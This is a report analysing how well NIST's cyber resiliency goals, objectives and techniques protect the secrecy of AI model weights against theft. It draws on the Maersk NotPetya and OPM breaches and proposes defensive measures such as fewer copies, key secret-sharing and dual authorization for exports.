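# Cyber resiliency and stolen model weights: what its goals and techniques can and cannot do for secrecy

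## What cyber resiliency is for, and how a stolen copy differs from an outage

Cyber resiliency is the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adversity affecting systems that depend on computers. While conventional computer security tries mainly to keep intruders out, cyber resiliency engineering assumes that some will get in and looks for ways to keep the organization working when they do. This is useful to any organization that needs to keep running, including companies that train large AI models. But a backup can't protect the file of numbers that makes up a trained model once a thief has a copy.

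The main reference on cyber resiliency is *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross et al., 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes security guidelines for federal bodies. It sets out a framework of 4 goals, 8 objectives and 14 techniques, with more specific approaches under each technique. The current version, SP 800-160 Volume 2, Revision 1, dates from December 2021. Ron Ross and Victoria Pillitteri of NIST wrote it with Richard Graubart, Deborah Bodeau and Rosalie McQuaid of the MITRE Corporation, a not-for-profit that had developed the underlying framework a decade earlier.

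Companies may use SP 800-160 Volume 2 or ignore it. The publication describes itself as a kind of tutorial, and organizations are meant to select the parts they need and adapt them. It also notes that two equally resilient designs can provide radically different capabilities. A security plan can therefore follow the publication faithfully and still contain little that keeps a secret.

### An intruder who gets in and stays

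Ross and colleagues focus on the advanced persistent threat, a well-resourced adversary, often a state, that pursues one target over a long period and adapts to its defenses. They assume that such an adversary will breach the defenses and establish a long-term presence, because modern systems are too large and complex to be free of flaws and a skilled attacker will always find some, whether in the software, the staff or the supply chain. The intrusion can go unnoticed for months or years, or never be noticed at all. Defenders also can't be certain that an intruder has gone, and one that has left may come back. Many of the techniques are therefore meant to work whether or not anyone has detected an attack.

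According to an appendix on the distinguishing features of cyber resiliency, a defender under these conditions should protect the organization's mission or business functions, "in contrast to focusing on the protection of information". The defender can sacrifice less important parts of a system to contain an attack. Sometimes, according to the appendix, the best available outcome is to slow the intruder long enough to finish the primary mission.

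When the draft came out in August 2021, Ross said in an interview for Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* that the aim is to absorb an attack and have the system "continue to operate, even if it's not in a perfect state". He compared older defenses to locks and window bars on a house, and newer ones to a house where every room also has a vault or a safe. That comparison is about theft, since he imagined burglars after jewelry and coin collections.

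The doctrine does address stolen information. Ross and colleagues name exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of data out of the owner's systems, among the main purposes of an advanced persistent threat, and they count unauthorized disclosure among the effects that resiliency engineering should reduce. The framework is also flexible enough for an AI developer to declare that keeping its model secret is part of its mission. The difficulty is that Ross and colleagues accept that a system may need to run for a time in an insecure state while it carries on through an attack or while its operators rebuild it. For a service, the risk ends when the insecure period ends, but that period may be long enough for a thief to copy a secret.

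### Secrecy, service and the weights of a model

Security engineers usually divide what they protect into three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody discloses information without authority, integrity means that nobody alters or destroys it without authority, and availability means that people can use it when they need it. An outage is a loss of availability, while theft by copying is a loss of confidentiality that can leave the other two properties intact, because the owner still has the original file, unchanged and working.

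Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), a US research organization, singled them out for protection because they are so expensive to produce. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. RAND also cited press reports of leaked models from Meta and Mistral, and judged that one or both were among the leading models of the day and had been "irreversibly leaked".

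RAND grades the protection of weights at five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL1 should stop amateur attackers, and SL5 should hold against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels are about preventing theft. RAND said that planning for harm after a theft is also important, but left it outside the scope of its work.

### Maersk, 2017: an outage

On June 27, 2017, the malware later known as NotPetya reached the Danish shipping group A.P. Moller-Maersk through the automatic update system of MeDoc, a Ukrainian program for filing tax returns. Within seven minutes it had infected 55,000 client machines and 7,000 servers, according to Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019). Banks said its makers had designed it to destroy a victim's ability to process data.

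The worst loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft service that records which people and machines may log on to a company's network. Maersk had backups of much else, but the index to them sat on an infected server. Then the company found one intact copy of the directory. A power cut in Lagos had taken a server offline, out of the malware's reach, and Maersk sent its corporate jet for the hard drive. Banks told this story in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), and reckoned that the drive saved as much as four weeks. (Popular retellings place the server in Ghana. Maersk's security chief Andy Powell, quoted in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, also says Lagos.)

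Powell says the recovery took nine days. *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, by Shepherd, quotes Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying it took ten, during which the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. Banks says the business took three months to be fully back online. These accounts are consistent if the shorter figures describe the core systems and the longest describes everything else.

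The cost estimates are harder to reconcile. Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017), published seven weeks after the attack, estimated the damage to the year's results at $200–300 million, most of it lost revenue. In 2019, Banks put lost revenue at $350 million, and in 2025 he put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The company's estimate to investors is the best documented, but it was early, and the true total may well be higher.

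Whichever figures are right, the damage could be measured in money, and it more or less came to an end. A good copy of the directory was as useful as the original, so one surviving copy could replace all the ruined ones. The loss was also confined to service. Maersk told investors that "no data breach or data loss to third-parties has occurred".

### The Office of Personnel Management, 2015: a stolen copy

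Two years earlier, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's personnel files, had suffered the opposite kind of loss. In June 2015 it disclosed an intrusion that affected the records of about 4.2 million current and former employees. Later that month it disclosed a separate intrusion into its background investigation files, which compromised sensitive information on 21.5 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015).

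The agency first estimated that the thieves had also taken the fingerprints of about 1.1 million people. In September, OPM (2015) raised the number to about 5.6 million because analysts had found fingerprint data in archived records that they had not examined before. The total number of people affected remained 21.5 million. The agency could make this correction only because it still had the records that the thieves had copied.

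Another server in Lagos would not have helped here, because the stolen fingerprints could not be replaced. OPM offered the victims identity-theft protection and promised to monitor for misuse, and an interagency group that included the FBI set out to study what an adversary could do with the prints. Federal experts thought the possibilities were limited at the time but warned that this could change as technology evolved. Officials believed that the theft was Chinese espionage, PBS reported, and the lasting worry was for intelligence officers whose prints a foreign service could now keep on file. The subtitle of the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) describes the damage to national security as lasting "more than a generation". That is a political judgment that nobody has measured, though fingerprints and intelligence careers do both last decades.

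Cyber resiliency draws on an older discipline, survivability engineering. Ross and colleagues quote a definition of survivability as limiting the impact of a "finite-duration disturbance". NotPetya was such a disturbance, and so was the OPM intrusion, in the sense that the intruders eventually lost their access, but the harm from the OPM theft continued afterward. Ross and colleagues extend the older ideas to attackers who stay hidden inside a system for a long time, but this doesn't help with the stolen copies of the fingerprints, which were outside OPM's system.

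### Which secrets an owner can take back

Some thefts of information are less final than this one, depending on what makes the secret valuable to the thief.

| Kind of secret | Examples | What ends its value to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable | Passwords, access keys | The owner changes it, and whoever checks it refuses the old one |
| Perishable | An unannounced merger, the route of a convoy | The event takes place, or the plan changes |
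| Irrevocable | Fingerprints, model weights | Nothing the owner does afterwards |

A server that checks a password keeps a scrambled record of it, scrambles whatever a user types in, and compares the two. When the owner changes the password, the server replaces its record and rejects the old password from then on. A thief who stole the old password still knows it, but it was worth stealing only because the server accepted it. Rotation, the routine replacement of passwords and keys, therefore works only where another party must accept the secret each time someone uses it, and where that party follows the owner's instructions.

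If a stolen encryption key is also used to log in somewhere, the owner can have it refused there. But if the thief has already copied files encrypted with that key, replacing it doesn't protect those files, because the thief can still decrypt them with the old key on their own computer, without anyone's approval.

The same division applies to fingerprints. Fortune (2015) pointed out after the OPM breach that people can't change their fingerprints as easily as their passwords. A bank or a phone maker could still stop accepting fingerprints as proof of identity, which would make a stolen print useless for logging in. The intelligence officer has no such remedy, because OPM can't stop a foreign border guard from comparing a traveler's finger with the stolen file.

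Delaying a thief is enough to protect a secret that only matters for a short time. If a convoy arrives on Thursday and a thief can't get its route until Friday, the route has stayed secret for as long as it needed to. NIST's modest hope of slowing an intruder until the mission is over suits this kind of secret very well.

Neither remedy suits weights well. To run a stolen model, a thief loads its weights into the memory of suitable chips, which combine them with the user's input, layer by layer, to compute an answer. The calculation needs nothing from the original owner. RAND lists only two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model. One is computing power, which it estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which is harder to keep secret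 than the weights and which a thief might infer from them.

A stolen copy will keep giving the same answers even if the owner cancels every password in the company, retrains the model and switches off the old version. The copy may become less valuable as better models appear, but the owner doesn't control when that happens. Encryption helps if the thief took the file without the key, but not once the thief has the unencrypted weights.

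The claim to be tested is that removing the intruder and restoring the system leaves the thief's copy untouched. The owner's recovery work affects only machines it controls, and the copy is on a machine it does not control. A developer whose weights were stolen could rebuild every server without any customer noticing an interruption, and that would be a success by the standard of continued operation.

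The claim applies only once a usable copy has left the developer's network. An intruder who has spent a month in that network may not have the weights yet, and may never get them. RAND put the weights of the biggest models of 2024 in the range of terabytes, expected them to grow, and thought their size would make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

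## Testing the four goals and eight objectives against theft of weights

Suppose an intruder enters an AI developer's network in March, copies the weights of its best model over a few nights in April, and leaves. In June the company finds traces of the intrusion, rebuilds the affected machines and fixes the flaw that let the intruder in. No customer has noticed anything. Judged by the four goals of cyber resiliency, the company has done well, even though the model's weights were stolen.

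### The four goals in turn

Ross and colleagues define the goal Anticipate as to "maintain a state of informed preparedness for adversity". They mean having contingency plans for handling and investigating attacks, for newly discovered flaws and for compromised suppliers, informed by intelligence about what attackers are doing. Their strategies include deterrence, avoidance and prevention, as well as rehearsing the plans and continually changing the system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

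Nearly all of this carries over to theft, because it happens before the loss, while the owner can still protect the secret. The exception is making another backup, the ordinary way to prepare for an outage. At Maersk, a single disconnected copy of the company directory saved weeks of work, but another backup of model weights is another file to steal. A plan for weights should therefore begin with a list of every place where a usable copy exists, and then aim to reduce the number of those places.

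Withstand means to "continue essential mission or business functions despite adversity". The company in the example met this goal completely, since its service never stopped. According to Ross and colleagues, an organization doesn't have to detect an attack for the goal to be "meaningful and achievable", and the attacker's activity may go unnoticed or pass for a user's mistake. A design that copes with unnoticed damage protects service better than one that needs an alarm first, but it doesn't help against theft. A thief who copies a file has good reason to leave the service running, since an outage would bring engineers to look at the machines.

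The strategies listed under Withstand are more useful here than its definition:

- Absorption means "accepting some level of damage" to parts of a system while protecting the rest. A developer could accept the loss of a small piece of a weights file, which is usually of little use alone, but not the loss of the whole.
- Deflection means diverting an attack to something other than its target. A thief who spends April copying a decoy has not copied the model.
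- Discarding means removing parts of a system, or even all of it, on signs of damage. Taking the servers offline protects the weights if it happens before the copy is complete.

A developer can use all three to keep a secret if it aims them at that purpose, but the definition of the goal doesn't require it to.

Recover means to "restore mission or business functions during and after adversity", and it is the goal that fits weight theft worst. Ross and colleagues give three strategies for it, including reversion and reconstitution. Reversion returns a system to "a prior state that is known to be acceptable". The company can restore its own servers to an earlier state, but that doesn't delete the copy on the thief's computer. Reconstitution rebuilds critical functions to an acceptable level, for instance by serving customers from a spare cluster while engineers clean the main one. This helps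 the customers but doesn't affect the stolen copy.

Replacement, which means exchanging damaged or suspect parts for new ones, comes closest to a remedy because the developer could train a new model to replace the stolen one. But training a new model doesn't disable the old weights the way changing a password disables the old password, so whoever has a copy can still use it.

Recovery cannot reverse a theft of weights, but it is still worth the effort afterward, because an intruder who keeps a foothold can take the next model too and the company has other secrets to protect. Ross and colleagues point out that a system can also use recovery strategies when nobody has detected anything. For example, a developer that rebuilds its servers from trusted sources every week may prevent a theft by removing an intruder who needed three weeks to finish copying the weights.

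Adapt means to change the organization's functions, or the capabilities that support them, when it foresees new technology, new ways of operating or new threats. Its strategies are to correct known weaknesses, reduce the openings available to an attacker, and direct defenses at future threats. In the example, the repair made in June does not affect the copy taken in April, but it protects the model that the company finishes in the autumn. That protection may matter more than it seems, since the newer model is often more valuable. A developer that expects a state to try to steal its weights could make the same changes before any theft, and Adapt would then protect the present model as well.

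### The eight objectives

The goals are broad, and Ross and colleagues tell engineers to start their analysis from the eight objectives instead. The table shortens each objective, and the judgments in its last column are not NIST's.

| Objective | What the organization should do | Effect on the secrecy of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent or Avoid | Keep an attack from succeeding | Direct: no usable copy leaves |
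| Prepare | Keep realistic courses of action ready | Indirect: a plan to cut connections can interrupt a theft, while a plan to restore servers can't |
| Continue | Keep essential functions going for as long as possible | None, and possibly harmful if it keeps the thief's route open |
| Constrain | Limit damage | Direct, until the thief has a complete copy |
| Reconstitute | Restore as much function as possible | None for a copy already taken, though it may remove the intruder |
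| Understand | Know what the functions depend on and what state the resources are in | Indirect: shows where the weights are and who is reading them |
| Transform | Change working processes to handle attacks better | Protects weights not yet stolen, for example by reducing the staff who handle them |
| Re-Architect | Change the design of systems to handle attacks better | Protects weights not yet stolen, and may be what makes prevention possible |

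Only two of the eight objectives, "Prevent or Avoid" and "Constrain", directly affect whether a thief ends up with the model. Four others, "Prepare", "Understand", "Transform" and "Re-Architect", help by making those two work better, now or later. "Reconstitute" helps against a future theft, and "Continue" doesn't help.

Ross and colleagues describe both avoiding a threat and preventing it as feasible only "under restricted circumstances", because they assume that a skilled intruder will get in. If that holds equally for weights, prevention, the objective that matters most against theft, is also the least likely to succeed.

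It may not hold equally for theft. A theft succeeds only when a usable copy is somewhere the owner doesn't control, so an intruder who has got in, or even found the file, has not yet succeeded. To prevent theft, a developer has to stop one kind of file from leaving, which is a much narrower task than keeping intruders out of a corporate network. The file is very large, the developer knows where it should be, and there are few legitimate reasons to send it outside. These look like the sort of restricted circumstances in which prevention could work.

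Prevention is harder because the weights have to be in the memory of every machine that serves the model, and because researchers need to work with them. It is harder for a developer that runs its model on rented hardware in many data centers than for one that runs it in a single building. How far prevention is feasible therefore depends on where the developer puts the weights, which it often decides for commercial reasons.

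The Constrain objective has a different difficulty. Ross and colleagues apply it to critical or high-value assets, including those that hold sensitive information, and they count a reduced ability to keep information confidential as damage. They suggest isolating resources, moving them, or changing how people use them to limit "future or further damage". With a file of personnel records, the earlier this happens, the more records it protects. If the thieves at OPM had lost their connection halfway through copying the records, roughly half of the victims might have kept their privacy.

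Theft of weights is closer to all or nothing. A tenth of the file gives an intruder very little, and stopping the copy at 90 percent may still prevent nearly all the harm, but intervening five minutes after it finishes prevents none. The threshold may be somewhat below 100 percent, because a capable thief might repair small gaps by further training. Moving the weights to a safer server, a sensible way to limit further damage in most thefts, is useless once the copy is complete.

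Ross and colleagues also map the objectives to the goals. Prevent or Avoid supports Anticipate and Withstand, and Constrain supports Withstand and Recover. Continue also supports Withstand, the goal that a company can meet while its weights are being stolen. An executive who makes Withstand the top priority has not yet decided anything about theft, because the engineers could spend the money on spare capacity or on keeping the weights inside, and either would support the goal.

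### Continuing to run and staying secure

These two uses of the money can conflict as well as compete for funds. Ross and colleagues tolerate periods of insecure operation that are meant to serve the Continue or Reconstitute objectives, and they leave the people responsible to weigh the risk against the other properties they want.

Many services can reasonably keep running in a weakened condition. A payments company might run for an afternoon with some of its monitoring switched off, because each hour offline costs money and its staff can trace and often reverse a fraudulent payment later. For weights, an afternoon could be far too long, since two terabytes can cross a link of ten gigabits per second in about 27 minutes if nothing slows the transfer. Keeping the weights secret may mean stopping the system, or at least cutting it off from the outside world, when the doctrine would allow it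 to keep running.

Ross and colleagues also say that a system should be "securely resilient", which they define as able to preserve a secure state through a disruption, including while it switches between normal and degraded modes. They list heightened protection during rebuilding among the aims of Reconstitute, and they warn that an attacker may exploit the confusion of a recovery to gain a new foothold. They don't say how to choose between exposure and downtime when a system must accept one or the other. A manager who doesn't know that exposure is permanent will probably choose wrongly.

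The framework also covers outages that defenders cause. Ross and colleagues observe that when the harm is quiet, such as theft, the disruption may come from the response, as defenders remove suspect components from the system. A developer that took its servers offline for six hours to stop a theft would therefore do worse on the Continue objective than one that let the theft finish.

Safety engineers have a way around this: they define certain states as unacceptable and design the system so that it doesn't enter them. Ross and colleagues accept that such states can constrain a resiliency design. A developer could treat unencrypted weights on a machine with an unrestricted route to the internet as an unacceptable state, which operators may not enter even briefly to keep the service up. Operators would then keep the service running as well as they could within that limit. Deciding what evidence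 should trigger a shutdown is a separate and difficult problem, but operators with such a rule at least know to favor shutting down when they are unsure.

### How NIST treats disclosure

A defender of the doctrine could fairly object that theft has never been left out of it. The risk model in Ross and colleagues counts disclosure as a harm and includes damage to outsiders, such as people whose personal details a thief obtains. It also covers thefts of sensitive information that disrupt nothing. The appendix of security controls that support cyber resiliency includes monitoring for disclosure and for unauthorized replication of information.

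A defender of the framework could add that it is meant to be used alongside ordinary security. Ross and colleagues assume that ordinary security is already in place, and they say that the four goals "complement" confidentiality, integrity and availability. On this view, it is unfair to criticize resiliency for not keeping secrets, because that is the job of ordinary security.

I think most of this is right, but a developer that relied only on the list of cyber resiliency controls would not vet the staff who handle the weights and would have little physical security. In compiling that list, Ross and colleagues generally exclude controls "largely focused on keeping the adversary out", such as the management of user identifiers and control over physical access. They also exclude personnel security, and they say that finding vulnerabilities is not the focus of cyber resiliency. Anyone judging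 a plan should therefore check that it adds staff vetting and physical security from another source.

The best argument for the doctrine is that organizations may tailor it, so a developer can declare that keeping the weights secret is itself an essential function. Withstand then requires keeping the weights secret despite an intruder, which is what the developer needs, and Continue becomes helpful instead of an obstacle. Tailoring therefore fixes one of the two goals that fit badly. It makes the problem with the other, Recover, clearer, because Recover now requires restoring secrecy after a theft, and none of the three recovery strategies can do that.

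The developer might choose a different mission, with staying ahead of its competitors as the essential function. It could then recover from theft by building a better model, which would restore its lead. This is a legitimate choice for a company worried mainly about revenue. But a better model doesn't stop someone from using the stolen one to do harm, because the stolen model is as capable as before. A developer that promises recovery from a theft of weights should therefore say which of these losses it means.

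NIST makes the central point in *Data Confidentiality* (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024), a practical guide to detecting and responding to data breaches that it produced with MITRE. The guide states that nothing can "undo" the effects of a loss of confidentiality, because the owner has "no guaranteed method" of retrieving every copy. In NIST's earlier guides on damaged data, by contrast, recovery could mean rolling the data back to a time before anyone altered it. After a loss of confidentiality, the owner can only soften the financial and other consequences by non-technical means and apply the lessons at earlier stages next time.

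Fisher and colleagues still use the word "recover", but they use it to mean containing the breach so that no more data gets out, and establishing how much already has. They write about business and personal data in general, and don't apply the point to the goals of cyber resiliency or to model weights. The test of each goal and objective here is an inference from their observation and from the definitions in Ross and colleagues.

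### When the thing to protect is information

NIST SP 800-172 also applies resiliency directly to information. It covers controlled unclassified information, which the US government wants protected although it is not classified. It applies when contractors and other outside organizations hold this information in connection with a critical program or a high-value asset. NIST released the current version, Revision 3, on May 13, 2026, to replace the first edition, published in February 2021. Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues wrote the first edition, and four of its six authors also worked on the cyber resiliency framework.

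The new version of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) is meant to further protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of this information against advanced persistent threats. NIST says the requirements support cyber resiliency objectives, and that the revision expands the requirements on access control, network separation, asset management and the supply chain. It also adds mappings to the protection strategies and adversary effects in SP 800-160. So the people who developed the doctrine think it can help keep information confidential.

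But the requirements don't rely on resiliency alone for this. They supplement a more basic set, SP 800-171. ComplianceForge, a compliance vendor, summarizes the intended outcomes as an architecture that resists penetration, operations that limit damage, and cyber resiliency and survivability. The first outcome is close to the objective Prevent or Avoid, and the second is close to Constrain. So when the asset is information, the guidance combines resiliency with keeping intruders out and limiting what they can take.

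A developer could use these requirements to protect its weights, but they don't necessarily bind it, and a claim of compliance doesn't necessarily mean very much. The requirements apply only where a federal agency selects them and writes them into a contract or other agreement, and Pillitteri and Ross don't expect an agency to select all of them. Two contractors could therefore both satisfy SP 800-172 with quite different protections. To judge a claim of compliance in a security plan, a reader needs to know which requirements it covers and whether they apply to the machines that hold the weights.

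NIST itself contrasts cyber resiliency with zero trust, an approach to security in which the system doesn't trust a person or machine just for being inside the company network, and so checks each request for access. Ross and colleagues say the two approaches share assumptions about the threat, since both expect attackers on the inside. But cyber resiliency serves the mission, while zero trust is focused on "preventing unauthorized access to data and services".

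That purpose is much closer to what an owner of weights needs. Ross and colleagues also expect more specific things of a zero trust design, namely comprehensive monitoring, fine-grained, risk-based access controls, and automated security. A developer with limited time would probably do better to start with zero trust and then add resiliency measures than to do the reverse. The two overlap, because some resiliency techniques, such as dividing a system into separate parts and restricting privileges, are essential to zero trust.

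Zero trust also leaves a gap in protecting weights, because some machines must be allowed to load the model for anyone to use it. An intruder who takes over one of those machines can make requests that look legitimate, and identity checks may not stop them. The developer still needs to limit what an authorized machine can send out.

### Four goals for an irrevocable secret

The four goals can be rewritten for an asset that its owner can't recover once it is stolen. The wording below is this report's proposal, not NIST's. It keeps the four names so that a developer can compare it with an existing resiliency plan.

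| Goal | Rewritten for an irrevocable secret | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Know where every usable copy is, keep the number small, and decide in advance who may stop the service to protect them | An investigator finds a copy that nobody had listed |
| Withstand | Keep a complete, usable copy from leaving while an intruder is inside, at the expense of service if necessary | A copy leaves, even if no customer notices |
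| Recover | Remove the intruder and check the defenses before putting the secret back into use, and treat any copy that has left as permanently lost | The weights return to a machine that the intruder may still control |
| Adapt | Make the next secret harder to steal, and reduce the harm that a lost copy could do | A thief could take the next model by the same route |

By these goals, the company in the example failed in April, when the copy was stolen, and nothing it did in June could change that. It could still do well on Recover and Adapt, but neither would get the model back.

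The rewritten Withstand goal creates two risks. If certain alarms stop the service, a vandal who learns what triggers them can cause an outage without breaking anything. An intruder might also trigger false alarms until the operators tire of them and raise the threshold. These risks are more serious for a developer whose customers depend on the model for urgent work, and such a developer might reasonably accept a greater chance of theft. It might also separate the machines so that it can isolate some without stopping them all, which would ease the trade-off between outages and theft.

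A developer also has a service to run, and NIST's original wording suits that service well. It would be sensible to keep one set of goals for the service and another for the weights, and to write down which takes priority when they conflict. This could happen in the first step of the analysis that Ross and colleagues recommend, in which the people responsible for a system interpret and rank the goals and objectives. Ross and colleagues note that these people often have different concerns. For example, a head of sales will tend to rank Continue first, while a head of security will tend to rank Constrain first. It is better for them to argue this out before an intrusion than while the weights are being transferred.

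## Sorting the fourteen techniques by their effect on secrecy

Twelve of the fourteen techniques in Ross and colleagues work against fires and failures as well as attackers, so most of them aren't aimed specifically at theft. The table sorts all fourteen by their effect on a file's secrecy. The purposes are shortened from NIST's, and the grouping is this report's. The last column shows how many of the nine exfiltration methods in the publication's Appendix F each technique is listed against.

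| Group | Technique | NIST's purpose | Effect on the secrecy of weights | Methods, of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps keep the secret | Privilege Restriction | Limit what authorized people, or thieves using their credentials, can do | Fewer people and programs can read or export the weights | 0 |
| | Segmentation | Confine an intruder to the part of the system already entered | An intruder in the office network doesn't reach the weights | 1 |
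| | Realignment | Cut links between critical and noncritical services | Fewer routes lead to the weights or away from them | 1 |
| | Non-Persistence | Keep resources only for as long as necessary | Fewer stray copies and open connections | 2 |
| | Coordinated Protection | Make an attacker overcome several safeguards that work together | No safeguard leaves a way around another | 3 |
| Helps only if it acts in time | Analytic Monitoring | Detect attacks and show their extent | Can raise an alarm before the copy is complete | 9 |
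| | Contextual Awareness | Understand dependencies and attackers' habits | Shows which machines matter and what a shutdown would affect | 0 |
| | Adaptive Response | Respond quickly and appropriately | Can cut off a transfer | 0 |
| Depends on the approach chosen | Deception | Mislead an attacker or hide critical assets | Encryption protects the weights, decoys may delay a thief, and hidden marks help only afterward | 9 |
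| | Diversity | Stop one flaw from disabling everything | Helps between successive barriers, harms between parallel copies | 3 |
| | Dynamic Positioning | Speed recovery and make assets harder to find | Splitting the weights helps, moving whole copies may not | 9 |
| | Unpredictability | Leave an attacker unsure what protections to expect | Depends on the technique it accompanies | 0 |
| | Substantiated Integrity | Detect corrupted data, software or hardware | Can't see copying, but can verify the machines that hold keys | 8 |
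| Harms secrecy unless constrained | Redundancy | Reduce the consequences of losing information or services | Every full copy is another one to steal | 3 |

### Reading the exfiltration entries

Appendix F builds on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of methods that attackers have used in real intrusions. The nine exfiltration methods range from scheduled network transfers to carrying data out on a removable drive. For each, Ross and colleagues list possible countermeasures, the techniques behind them and the effects they might have.

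The counts are a poor guide to a technique's value. Privilege Restriction scores zero, even though a thief who can't read the weights can't send them out, because the exfiltration entries cover only the last step of a theft. The entries for the step before, in which an intruder gathers the data, include privilege limits, encryption and the other three techniques that score zero. The analysis also leaves out conventional security measures and considers only direct effects. Ross and colleagues say it can't assess how strongly an attacker would feel any of those effects.

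The listed effects are more informative than the counts. The most useful effect for an irrevocable secret is "preempt", which means the theft can't happen. In the exfiltration entries, only Non-Persistence and Realignment have this effect. Non-Persistence closes unneeded connections, and Realignment disables unneeded features, such as support for removable drives. Splitting data into fragments, an approach within Dynamic Positioning, is listed against all nine methods, but it only delays the thief or increases the effort required. Delaying the theft of weights helps only if the defenders use the time.

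Redundancy's three entries don't count against its place in the table, because they concern duplicate filters on the traffic between parts of a network, which can catch what a single filter misses. Backups and duplicates of the data itself appear elsewhere in the appendix, as remedies for destruction. Ross and colleagues also warn that redundancy needs careful management because it can increase the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can get in or take data out.

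### What another copy costs

Suppose a developer keeps a complete copy of its weights at each of three sites. Every year, each copy has a 2% chance of being destroyed and a 2% chance of being stolen, and events at one site don't affect the others. The developer loses the model only if all three copies are destroyed in the same year, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0008%. But a thief needs only one copy, and the chance that none is stolen is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, so the chance of at least one theft is 5.9%.

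If the developer instead cuts the file into three fragments and keeps one at each site, the figures swap, because the thief has to succeed at all three sites and a failure at any one of them destroys the model.

A third arrangement lets any two of the three pieces rebuild the whole, so the whole is lost only if at least two sites fail. The chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98, or 0.1176%. Adding the 0.0008% chance that all three fail gives a total of about 0.12%. The same calculation gives the chance that a thief steals enough pieces to rebuild the whole.

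| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing the model | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 2% | 2% |
| Three full copies | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| Three fragments, all required | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Three pieces, any two sufficient | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Compared with a single copy, the last arrangement cuts both risks by a factor of about 17. A developer can get this benefit without dividing terabytes of weights, by encrypting the file and dividing the tiny key with a standard cryptographic method called secret sharing. Any two shares rebuild the key, but one share alone reveals nothing about it. The developer can then keep encrypted backups in several places, because a thief who takes one still needs the key. This is the main way to constrain Redundancy, and it fits NIST's advice, given by Ross and colleagues, that backups should protect the confidentiality of what they hold.

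The yearly figures understate the risk of theft. A site can replace a share it loses, but a thief who copies one share can keep it and copy a second in a later year. Over three years, the chance that a thief gets two of the three shares is about 1.0%. If the developer issues fresh shares each year and destroys the old ones, the chance falls to about 0.35%, because an old share doesn't combine with a new one. Fresh shares don't stop a thief who has already rebuilt the key from using it.

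### Why the real odds are worse

These figures assume that the sites fail independently, which real sites rarely do. Suppose one administrator's account can reach all three, and a thief has a 1% chance each year of taking it over. The chance that the thief gets all three fragments rises more than a thousandfold, from 0.0008% to just over 1%. With three full copies, the chance that the thief gets at least one rises only from 5.9% to 6.8%. Dividing a secret therefore adds little protection unless the developer also divides control over the pieces, and who administers the sites is a more important part of the plan than how many there are.

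Shared software has the same effect. If all three sites run the same storage system, a thief who finds one flaw can use it at every site. Ross and colleagues advise combining redundancy with diversity because malicious software can spread among identical machines. They also warn that separate systems tend to converge. For example, an organization that runs its telephones over the internet can't count phone, email and instant messaging as separate ways to communicate.

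Even well-divided weights have to be brought together to run the model. Large models are often spread over many chips, so each chip holds only a fragment, but fast links join the chips and the same software controls them. An intruder who takes over that software may be able to collect every piece.

A busy service also needs many such groups of chips, each holding a complete model. If a developer runs 200 groups and each has an independent 0.1% yearly chance of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy in a year is 18%. If the groups are identical, the chance could be much nearer 0.1%, because a flaw would expose all of them or none. The true figure is probably in between, and nobody outside the developer can estimate it.

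### Few places or many

One of NIST's design principles is to "make resources location-versatile". Ross and colleagues reason that a service or database tied to one place can become a single point of failure, and therefore a high-value target. They suggest copying resources, distributing them or making them easy to move. RAND recommends nearly the opposite for weights, centralizing all copies on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems.

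Both are sensible advice, the first against outages and the second against theft. NIST's framework also supports RAND's advice. Another of its principles is to reduce attack surfaces, partly because attackers then have to concentrate on a few places that defenders can watch more closely. When Ross and colleagues map their design principles to one another, neither location versatility nor redundancy supports reducing attack surfaces. An engineer can't maximize all the principles at once, and for weights RAND's choice is better.

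The developer has to restrict only the sites where machines can decrypt the model, and it could keep two or three of these so that a fire at one doesn't end the service. Customer accounts, websites and the software that receives requests can run in many other places without a copy of the weights. Encrypted backups can be stored in those places too, as long as the decryption keys stay at the restricted sites.

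RAND notes that customers expect models to be available online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of a task force on SL5 protection, left open whether a developer could continue to serve a model at all at that level. She also said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centers. For a developer with weights on such machines, removing those copies is probably a better first step than anything more elaborate.

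### Restricting who can read the weights

RAND also recommends reducing the number of people with access to the weights. According to RAND, most uses don't require flexible read access to the full weights, so a developer can put the weights behind "copy-resistant interfaces". A researcher might submit an experiment and get back the results, while the weights stay on the machine that runs it. Some research needs the model's internal values, and the interface can supply those in limited amounts, backed by a limit on all data leaving the machine.

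People sometimes have to move the weights, for example to a new data center. Ross and colleagues recommend dual authorization for critical actions, which here means that two people must approve an export. An engineer files a request naming the file, the destination and the reason, and a colleague from another team checks it. Each signs with a separate physical security key. The service that holds the decryption keys verifies both signatures before it releases anything, so a thief who controls only one account can't complete the export.

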